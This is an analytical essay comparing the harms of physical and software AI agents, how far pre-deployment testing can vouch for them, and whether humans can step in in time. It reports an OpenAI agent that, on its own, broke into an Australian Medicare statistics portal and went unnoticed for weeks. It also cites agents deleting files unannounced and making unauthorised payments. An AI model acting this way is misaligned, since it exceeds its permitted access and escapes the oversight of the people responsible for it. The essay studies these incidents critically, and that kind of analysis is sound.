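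Two more patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and both are suing in Texas. One spent five days in intensive care and had a section of her skull removed to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later she still found it hard to walk without a brace. The other patient's lawyers allege that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, which Acclarent denies. Its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any alleged injury.

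The rise from eight reports to at least 100 doesn't prove that the AI caused the injuries. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that nobody can assign blame from them alone. The counts also leave out how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. If use grew tenfold, a tenfold rise in reports would mean no change in risk. People may also report more problems with a device once they have heard that it contains AI. The same surgeon operated on both stroke patients, so those two cases don't isolate the effect of the software from other factors they shared.

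For other devices, a review may confirm far fewer errors than were reported. Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports about devices on the agency's list of products that use AI, and about 8% mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that heart monitors made by Medtronic had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one and that no patient was harmed, but as the manufacturer it is not a neutral judge.

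Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence of a problem. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. That was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But many recalls are for faults that hurt nobody.

The evidence about cars is clearer about what happened, and the harm in the best-known recent case was much smaller. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a file from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the time of day and the children nearby.

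Much of the severity of such a collision depends on choices made before the child appears. If a car brakes steadily at a rate $a$ over a distance $d$, its speed at impact is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$$

where $v$ is its speed when the brakes engage. Take an invented case in which the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared and has 8 metres left. At 10 metres per second (22 mph), it stops in time. At 11, it hits the child at 3 metres per second. At 13, it hits the child at about 7.5. A car that is 30% faster at the start goes from no collision to a potentially serious one, even though its perception and brakes work equally well in both cases. This is a good reason for investigators to look at the car's approach as well as its reaction.

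### False citations and a breached portal

The longest public list of mistakes in AI-written text comes from court decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. He had identified 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

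The number of cases involving invented citations seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. However, some of the decline may reflect delays in adding cases to the database. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 cases there on 12 October. The total rose by 150 in the next six weeks. Only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been decisions from earlier quarters. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise too as more decisions are added.

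These cases are only indirect evidence about agents, because many probably involve a person who copied text from a chatbot. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves. The cases still show the consequences of a text error that gets past the person who should have checked it.

The direct penalty is usually small. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving a lawyer. Only 158 had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. These figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's fees. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. According to Charlotin, the court also dismissed the claims with prejudice, which means nobody can bring them again. For a client with a good case, the dismissal could cost far more than the penalty.

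Other people also lose time and money. In a ruling described in *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented cases waste the court's and the opposing party's resources, and can damage the reputation of judges falsely named as having written them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported judges' complaints that the problem distracts them from the merits of their cases.

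OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Acting on its own, it then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and no deleted data.

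OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about a day and a half later. The Australian government's inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged the timing and method of this disclosure inadequate. It also concluded that the incident's immediate effects mattered less than what the incident revealed about the country's preparedness.

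The response has cost much more than the damage to the server. OpenAI is spending more than US$500,000 a day to review data about what its agents did, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026). It has also promised money for Australian cyber defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026).

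### Who pays, who notices and what limits the loss

| Case | Who bears the loss | When someone noticed | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruDi injuries (alleged) | The patient | Sometimes during surgery, sometimes after the patient went home | Little, once the instrument cuts an artery |
| Santa Monica collision | The child | The same day | The car's speed at impact |
| False citations | The client, the opponent and the court | When a judge or opponent looked up the case | Often the value of the lawsuit |
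| Medicare portal | The Australian government, and OpenAI for its review | OpenAI within 54 days, the agency after 84 | What the server held and what the agent tried to do |

In all four cases, at least some of the loss falls on people who didn't choose to use the AI or had little say in it. Whoever decides how much checking to do will tend to count only their own share of that loss. Suppose a lawyer can check every citation in a brief for $100, and there is a 2% chance that one is false. If the lawyer expects a $3,000 penalty for a false citation, the expected loss is $60, which is less than the cost of checking. If a false citation would also cost the client, the opponent and the court a total of $10,000, the expected loss to everyone is $260, and checking is worth the money. These figures are invented, apart from the penalty, but the same gap between private and total loss can arise when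 a hospital saves staff time with a device whose errors harm patients.

Physical harm is usually discovered sooner. Waymo told NHTSA about the collision on the day it happened, whereas Services Australia learned about the breach only because OpenAI reviewed its records. Delay is expensive if a fault repeats. Suppose a billing agent makes ten $200 errors a day. The loss is $2,000 if someone notices within a day, but $166,000 if it takes 83 days, as OpenAI's email did.

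But people can notice an injury without knowing what caused it. The first of the two TruDi strokes followed an operation in June 2022, and the parties were still disputing the software's role in 2026. If the software was at fault, it stayed in use while they argued. One premise of the protection view is that investigators can usually trace physical accidents to a product. That seems right for a car with cameras and a log, but the premise is weaker when a skilled person acts on the machine's output.

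Caps on losses are easier to set in software, at least for money. A company can forbid its billing agent to issue a refund above $500 without approval. It should also limit the daily total, or the agent could issue a thousand refunds of $499. Contracts can cap losses too. Deloitte corrected a report it had written for an Australian government department for A$439,000, and refunded part of the fee, after academics found invented references in it, according to the AI Incident Database. But a refund doesn't cover the harm from any bad decisions officials might base on such a report, and a spending limit doesn't help when an agent discloses a secret.

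Limits on a robot's speed and force make the worst injuries less likely, but no engineer can cap the medical bill the way a bank caps a transfer. This is probably the best evidence here for the physics view.

### Does physical harm stay local while software harm spreads?

Each accident in Santa Monica and in the operating rooms hurt one person, but other machines may share the fault that caused it and pose the same risk wherever they operate. An estimated 3,067 vehicles used the same generation of driving system as the car that hit the child, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

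A false citation is a software error that usually affects only the case in which it is filed, and the 2,334 decisions come from many separate mistakes. The error could spread if a judge relied on an invented precedent and later courts followed the ruling. This risk isn't entirely hypothetical, because Vaquill found judges among the roughly 20 US entries that involved neither a lawyer nor a self-represented party.

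The Medicare agent better supports the claim, since it moved from one organisation's website to another's in search of the same data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural. An early report, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026), said the breach might extend to three other government systems. However, Australia's prime minister said there had been no "broader compromises" to the country's network, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The agent moved between organisations easily, but it is known to have done only slight damage.

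How far a mistake spreads depends more on how many people rely on what the agent changes than on whether the agent works with software or physical equipment. An agent that deletes a shared database can hurt every customer who relies on it, as happened at the software company PocketOS, and one that opens the wrong valve at a waterworks can hurt everyone who drinks the water. Mistakes in software do tend to spread further because more people often depend on it, but more people depend on a dam than on a spreadsheet on one person's laptop.

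Small harms can also add up when they affect many people. An error that costs 100,000 people $5 each is as expensive as the robot's $500,000 accident. Most people would still rather lose $5 than take a 1 in 100,000 risk of a stroke, and a comparison based only on expected loss leaves out this preference unless the dollar value assigned to a stroke reflects it.

### What would settle the question

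This evidence best supports the consequences view, because the severity of mistakes varies so much within each kind of agent. A machine's error can cause minor injuries or, if the TruDi allegations are true, lasting disability. A false citation can lead to a warning or the end of a lawsuit. But the cases don't show how often each outcome occurs, and they were collected in different ways. US rules require Waymo to report crashes like the one in Santa Monica, and court decisions are mostly public. OpenAI had to search billions of its own runs to find the Medicare breach, and most companies that use agents have probably never searched theirs. The apparent gap in severity could partly reflect these differences in reporting.

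Rates would be the most useful data. For TruDi, researchers would need to compare injuries per 1,000 operations with and without the machine learning software, for similar patients and surgeons. For court filings, they would need a random sample of briefs written with AI, including those nobody challenged. PM&C recommends that Australia consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, which could give investigators a record of software failures closer to the one they have for cars.

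A hospital could run the most direct comparison, since it may have both agents that draft drug orders and controllers that adjust infusions. It could record every error, whether anyone caught it in time and, if not, how much it harmed the patient. If harm per task differed more between two drafting agents than between the drafting agents and the controllers, the consequences view would be right about the harm mistakes do. If the controllers consistently did more harm per task, even with the same drugs, that would favour the physics view, while consistently more harm from the drafting agents would favour the protection view.

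## What testing can show before an agent is put to work

A hospital can't count an agent's harmful errors until the agent is at work, so before then it has to rely on tests. On the physics view, tests reveal more about an agent that drafts drug orders than about one that controls an infusion, because developers can copy a hospital's records but not its patients. The protection view puts more weight on a machine's long operating record. The consequences view puts more weight on how other people react to the agent, which is hard to test for either kind of agent.

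### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the hospital tries the drafting agent on copies of old patient records and it makes no errors. If $p$ is the agent's true chance of an error on each run, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below $p$, the hospital needs enough runs that an agent with error rate $p$ would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all:

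$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, when $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. To show fewer than one error in 1,000 runs, the hospital therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. To rule out a disaster that happens once in a million tasks, like the invoice that exposed a customer's medical history, it would need about three million.

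The 95% confidence level means that an agent that errs once in 1,000 runs on average would fail 95% of such tests and pass one in 20. A hospital that wanted 99% confidence would need about 4,600 clean runs. Errors during the test raise the number of runs needed to support the same claim at 95% confidence, to about 4,700 in total after one error and about 6,300 after two.

Running this many tests is practical for a text agent. If each run takes ten minutes, 100 copies of the agent can finish 3,000 runs in five hours. A robot that empties dishwashers would have to empty a real one 3,000 times, and someone would have to refill it each time. The physics view is right that this is a large advantage for text agents.

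The rule also rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The test cases resemble real ones. Suppose that 5% of real patients have duplicate records, the test set contains none of them, and the agent gets 10% of them wrong. Its real error rate is at least one in 200, five times what the 3,000 clean runs seemed to rule out.
- The runs are independent. If the hospital uses 300 patients ten times each, and errors depend mostly on the patient, it has something closer to 300 trials. They show only an error rate below 1%.
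- Someone notices every error. If the checker misses half of them, the hospital needs twice as many runs.
- The agent stays the same. A new model, a reworded instruction or an update to the record system can change the error rate.

Unrepresentative cases do the most damage, because running more of the same cases doesn't help.

### Road deaths and 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper for RAND, a US research organisation. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. At that rate, the formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, so a driverless car that was no safer would be unlikely to have none.

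Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before sale. The minimum distance they calculated, 275 million miles, would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths. Safer cars would need even longer tests because deaths would be rarer.

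Waiting for this evidence also has a drawback. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars might improve faster if companies deployed them early, which could save more lives overall. But a bad crash by an immature car could turn the public against the whole industry.

Fleets are now much larger than the 55 test cars Google had when Kalra and Paddock wrote. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 137 weeks. By March 2026, Waymo reported more than four million miles a week, which cuts the time to about 69 weeks, but 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years.

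### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their condition requires those miles to be free of deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* describes two of these crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars stopped at a light, including a Waymo, and killed a passenger in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed him. A third death followed in August 2026, when a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

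None of these accounts suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but the human death rate also includes deaths that a given driver didn't cause. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving safety, therefore divides each death among the vehicles in the crash. This gives Waymo 0.47 deaths in its first 127 million miles, compared with about 1.6 for average drivers over the same distance. The Argument accepts that this is too little data to show anything. Koopman says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would have to drive a billion miles before anyone could judge, and Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough yet.

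Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is much stronger.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Over 271 million miles, Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. In its September release, the company expressed its results as crashes avoided for the first time, reporting 841 fewer injury crashes in total (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*).

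Waymo takes its crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and counts them regardless of fault. It bases the human figures on police reports and traffic data from the same counties, leaving out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense neighbourhoods, so it weights the human rate towards the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police. Even without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

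Among crashes with other vehicles, the biggest improvement is at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes. The smallest, 48%, is in front-to-rear crashes, probably because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

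### Does the record hold up?

Waymo did this analysis itself, so the best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars. The companies had to report even slight scrapes, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that might have met this standard. Its rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against the cars.

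The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Much of the gap probably comes from Waymo's two adjustments and from the wider urban area that Teoh and colleagues cover. Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate in both analyses, by 90% in its own and by about 76% in theirs, so there is good reason to trust the direction of the result more than the exact percentage.

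Critics have raised several other problems:

- Empty cars. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury count without any improvement in driving. However, airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes that set off airbags are down by the same 82%.
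- Good weather. Koopman notes that most of the data comes from places with fairly easy conditions, such as Phoenix and the Bay Area. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after floodwater swept one of its cars away. The record is almost no evidence about snow.
- The choice of comparison. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a car could beat the average and still be worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't in itself make a deployment safe.
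- Professional drivers. A group called Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, a claim that Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says is wrong. On Waymo's latest figures, the city's for-hire cars would have to go about 90 million miles between crashes with a serious injury or death. That is roughly as far as average American drivers go between deaths alone, so the claim is implausible unless the group counted injuries differently for the two fleets.

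An average can also hide a specific fault. In September 2025, two months after Waymo's system passed 100 million miles, one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta as children were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before. The cars' low crash rate didn't show that they could handle school buses.

The software keeps changing too. Waymo pools crashes from all its versions because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. If a version stayed on the road for six weeks at four million miles a week, it would have about 16 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, while human drivers would have about 90 over the same distance. A version that drove as badly as people do would therefore stand out quickly. But average human drivers would have only about a quarter of a death over those 24 million miles, and no single version will ever drive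 enough miles to show its death rate.

Even with these limits, the record is the strongest evidence that people can gain assurance about a physical agent by exposing it to the world. It supports the protection view for a car with a defined operating domain and a regulator that collects crash reports. It is much weaker evidence about companies other than Waymo, the only one that publishes enough mileage to calculate rates. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president calling the cars safer "on a limited scale".

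This assurance also came after the cars entered service. Before releasing a version, Waymo relies on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, and it later uses the crash data to check that process. A company that wants to put the first general-purpose robot into homes has no such data, so it will probably turn to simulation.

### The simulation gap

A simulator predicts what will happen to a robot and the objects around it, usually by calculating their motion a few milliseconds at a time. The simulation gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. This gap can be large even when the simulator's equations are correct.

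For example, a robot that holds a plate between two fingers needs enough friction to support the plate's weight:

$$2\mu F \ge mg$$

Here $F$ is the force each finger applies, $\mu$ is how much the surfaces grip, $m$ is the plate's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A 0.6-kilogram plate weighs about 5.9 newtons. Suppose the developers set $\mu$ to 0.5 in the simulator, which is about right for their dry plates. Each finger then has to press with at least 5.9 newtons, and a robot that learns to press with 8 newtons never drops a plate. If $\mu$ is 0.2 for a wet plate, each finger has to press with at least 14.7 newtons. The robot will drop every wet plate it picks up, a problem that three million successful runs in the simulator wouldn't reveal.

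Developers can reduce the gap between simulation and the real world by varying friction, lighting and weight from run to run, so that the robot learns to cope with a range of values. This works for properties that they think to vary and can describe with a number. It is much harder to vary human behavior this way, such as a toddler reaching for a plate.

Simulators can still be useful for comparing robots. A 2024 study tested the same control models on real robot arms and in SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes, using tasks such as picking up a can and opening a drawer. Models that did well in the simulator tended to do well in reality.

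But a high correlation doesn't mean that the simulator gives the right failure rate. If three models succeed 95%, 90% and 85% of the time in simulation, and 65%, 60% and 55% of the time in reality, the correlation is perfect and every simulated score is 30 points too high. A developer could use these results to choose among the models, but a regulator couldn't use them to decide whether any of the models is safe. The tests also measured only whether the robot completed its task, so a robot that trapped someone's fingers while opening a drawer could still be counted as successful.

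The 3/p rule limits what a developer can conclude from simulated trials. If a developer repeats 300 simulated trials on a real robot and gets the same outcome every time, that shows the simulator is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases. Even after a million more simulated trials, the developer cannot conclude from these tests alone that the robot fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, because the simulator could be wrong more often than that.

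Cars are somewhat easier to simulate than household robots, because cars are meant to avoid contact, so the simulator doesn't have to model the grip on a wet plate accurately. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend partly on how the simulated people respond when the software drives differently from the person it replaced.

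Waymo can now compare its simulators with data from hundreds of millions of real miles. Erikk Cass of iMerit says makers of humanoid robots are about a decade behind in collecting this kind of data (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*). iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it has an interest in making this claim, but no home robot has a public record that resembles Waymo's.

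### How faithful are copies of software?

Stored data in a copy of a software environment behaves much as it does in the original, but a test also needs realistic users, other systems that respond as they normally would, and a correct answer key. The physics view depends on the assumption that the copy behaves like the original in these respects too.

τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, shows how this can go wrong. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database. As Rabanser and colleagues report, other researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, the agents' accuracy rose. The agents also seemed to judge their own performance better, because the test no longer marked them as overconfident when they were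 right.

Errors in a test can also make an agent look better than it is. MedAgentBench, the medical test environment described earlier, counts orders as successful even when the actual record server would reject them. A hospital that relied on it could record no failures in 3,000 runs, even if the agent regularly failed to place an order.

Copies also go out of date. A company may move its database, rename a field or change its date format after testing. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that testers make such changes on purpose and repeat the tests after deployment. Real customers also behave in ways that no copy includes. A customer may give the agent a false reason for a refund and tell thousands of others online that it worked.

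These flaws weaken the physics view but don't remove its advantage. Someone who finds a wrong answer in a test's answer key can correct it for everyone who uses the test, but no single correction can make a simulated kitchen match every real one. The consequences view is right that people's reactions are hard to simulate for both kinds of agent, which matters most for agents that deal with the public.

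### Fifteen models, twelve metrics

Even a perfect copy is of limited use if testers run each task once and report the average. Rabanser and colleagues measured more than the average for 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used the corrected part of τ-bench, which has 26 tasks, and GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning through several steps.

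One study ran every task five times and tried five rewordings of each instruction. In some runs it made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and in others it changed the names and formats the tools used. After each task, the agent was asked how confident it was. The study calculated twelve metrics in four groups from the results.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main results |
|---|---|---|
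| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same types of action, follow the same order and cost the same | Low for outcomes; similar actions, but in varying order |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, formats change or instructions are reworded | Good for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures, plus a score that combines the two | Better match in recent models; no clear gain in separation on GAIA |
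| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the breaches are | Fewer breaches in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

The metric for consistent outcomes shows how this differs from accuracy. For each task, it is

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails on all five. One that succeeds on four scores only 0.36. The metric rewards an agent for being steady, even if it is steadily wrong.

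If an agent fails on the same tasks every time, one round of tests will find those tasks, and its owner can give them to a person. If it fails at random, one successful run on a task is weak evidence that the next run will succeed.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks give an agent more ways to fail. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. They also acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. For example, someone who cares only about the result might not mind an agent that takes its steps in a different order each time.

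Both tests are far too small to rule out rare failures. A perfect record on 26 different tasks shows only that an agent's error rate on such tasks is below about 11%. For GAIA's 165 tasks, the figure is about 1.8%. Repeating each task five times helps measure consistency but adds few new situations. These tests can show that an agent often gets refunds wrong, but not whether it deletes a customer database once in 10,000 tasks.

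### Safety integrity levels

Engineers who build safety functions face the same arithmetic, and they handle it with safety integrity levels (SILs). IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four of these levels. Each applies to a particular safety function, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high, not to the whole machine. The standard uses one scale for functions that have to act once a year or less, and another for those that act more often or continuously.

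| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

By the 3/p rule, an engineer could show that a fuel valve meets the upper limit for SIL 3 with about 3,000 successful closures. For a function in continuous use, showing the same level would take 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 3,400 years on one machine.

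Engineers estimate how often a system will fail by breaking it into parts. They know from long experience how often a type of valve sticks. If each of two valves fails to close once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 times. In practice the same dirt or the same maintenance mistake can disable both, so engineers allow for shared causes.

Ordinary software doesn't wear out, so it has no comparable failure rate. It fails when its design is wrong for the situation. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how to write and check software, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. Developers specify what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test that code.

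A learned controller fits this process badly. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, and no particular line of code recognises one. The controller's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training, and retraining can change any of them. An engineer can measure how often the network misses pedestrians in a set of images, but that rate may not hold on a foggy night. The 2010 edition of the standard advises against using AI at SIL 2 and above, even for the narrow job of correcting faults.

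The usual solution is to assign no safety level to the learned controller and put a conventional safety function around it. This can make testing far more practical. Suppose a robot's controller makes a dangerous move less than once in 1,000 hours, and a separate mechanism fails to stop such a move less than once in 1,000 attempts. Together they let through less than one dangerous move in a million hours. Showing this by testing the whole system would take three million hours, whereas testing each part separately takes about 3,000 hours of operation and 3,000 trials of the stopping mechanism, with slightly lower overall confidence.

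The reduction in testing depends on the mechanism detecting the danger and not failing for the same reasons as the controller. It can detect an arm moving too fast, but not a soft toy on a hot stove. The same method works for a text agent whose errors a simple rule can catch, such as a refund above a set limit. This supports the protection view for bounded tasks, both physical and text-based, but does not answer the physics view's objection about open-ended decisions.

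Standards bodies have started to address learned systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI inside safety functions and the use of conventional safety functions around AI. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, also published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles.

Safety standards are less developed for robots that work near people. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity or standards. Koetsier expects humanoid robots to leave their safety cages within about 18 months of October 2026 and says that the standards are nowhere near ready. Office agents have no established equivalent of a safety integrity level (SIL)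 either, so each company that deploys one must decide how many error-free test runs are enough.

### Comparing predictions with results

Developers could check how well their tests predict real errors by publishing a predicted error rate before deployment and comparing it with the actual rate afterward. A hospital, for example, could predict a document-drafting agent's error rate from tests on copied records and an infusion controller's from tests on simulated patients, then have clinicians check a random sample of real cases.

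The physics view would gain support if the prediction for the drafting agent was accurate and the one for the controller wasn't. The protection view would gain support if the controller's past record in the same kind of ward predicted its future errors better than either set of tests did. If both predictions failed mainly where staff or patients had changed their behaviour in response to the agent, for instance by checking its work less carefully, the consequences view would be right about the real limit of testing.

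## Whether a person can watch and step in

Tests miss some errors, so hospitals and car companies also rely on people to catch an agent's mistakes while it works. On the physics view, these people will often be too slow to correct a physical agent. On the protection view, automatic mechanisms handle the urgent cases. On the consequences view, whether a person can step in depends on the time available, whatever the kind of agent.

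### A time budget

Someone who steps in has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The correction then needs time to take effect. It prevents the harm only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{effect}} \le T$$

where $T$ is the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm.

This example compares a person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car with a manager at an insurance company. The car is travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, when a van pulls out ahead. The person in the car is watching the road and can brake. The manager's AI agent has drafted a letter refusing a claim and can't send it without his approval. The example uses invented times and assumes the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

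| Step | Person watching the car | Manager approving the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 seconds (7 metres) | 2 hours, because he is in a meeting |
| Understand | 0.5 seconds (7 metres) | 10 minutes to read the file |
| Decide | 0.25 seconds (3.5 metres) | 5 minutes |
| Act | 0.25 seconds (3.5 metres) | A few seconds |
| Take effect | 2 seconds (14 metres) | Immediately |
| If nobody responds | The car hits the van | The letter stays unsent |

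The person in the car needs 35 metres to stop. She probably has less, because she can't tell that the car has failed to brake until it reaches the point where it would normally start. If that point is 30 metres from the van, she will hit the van at about 29 km/h even if she is paying full attention. She could brake earlier whenever she felt unsure, but then she would often override a car that was about to brake anyway.

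The manager takes more than two hours and still prevents any harm. The delay keeps the customer waiting for an answer, but the company can decide how long a wait it will accept.

### Software that doesn't wait

The manager has this time only because the agent has to wait for his approval. Many companies let agents act unattended because waiting removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

Suppose an agent has permission to email a company's 10,000 customers, and it offers them all a 90% discount instead of 9%. At 100 emails a second, it finishes in 100 seconds. An employee who sees the first puzzled reply after five minutes is too late to stop any of them. If the company had limited the agent to ten emails a minute, only about 50 would have gone out by then, but a correct mailing would also take almost 17 hours.

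Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than the people overseeing them can meaningfully review. The paper lists harmful actions that include deleting files without telling anyone, making unauthorised payments and exposing private data. It doesn't report how long anyone had to react, so it's unclear how often speed is the main problem.

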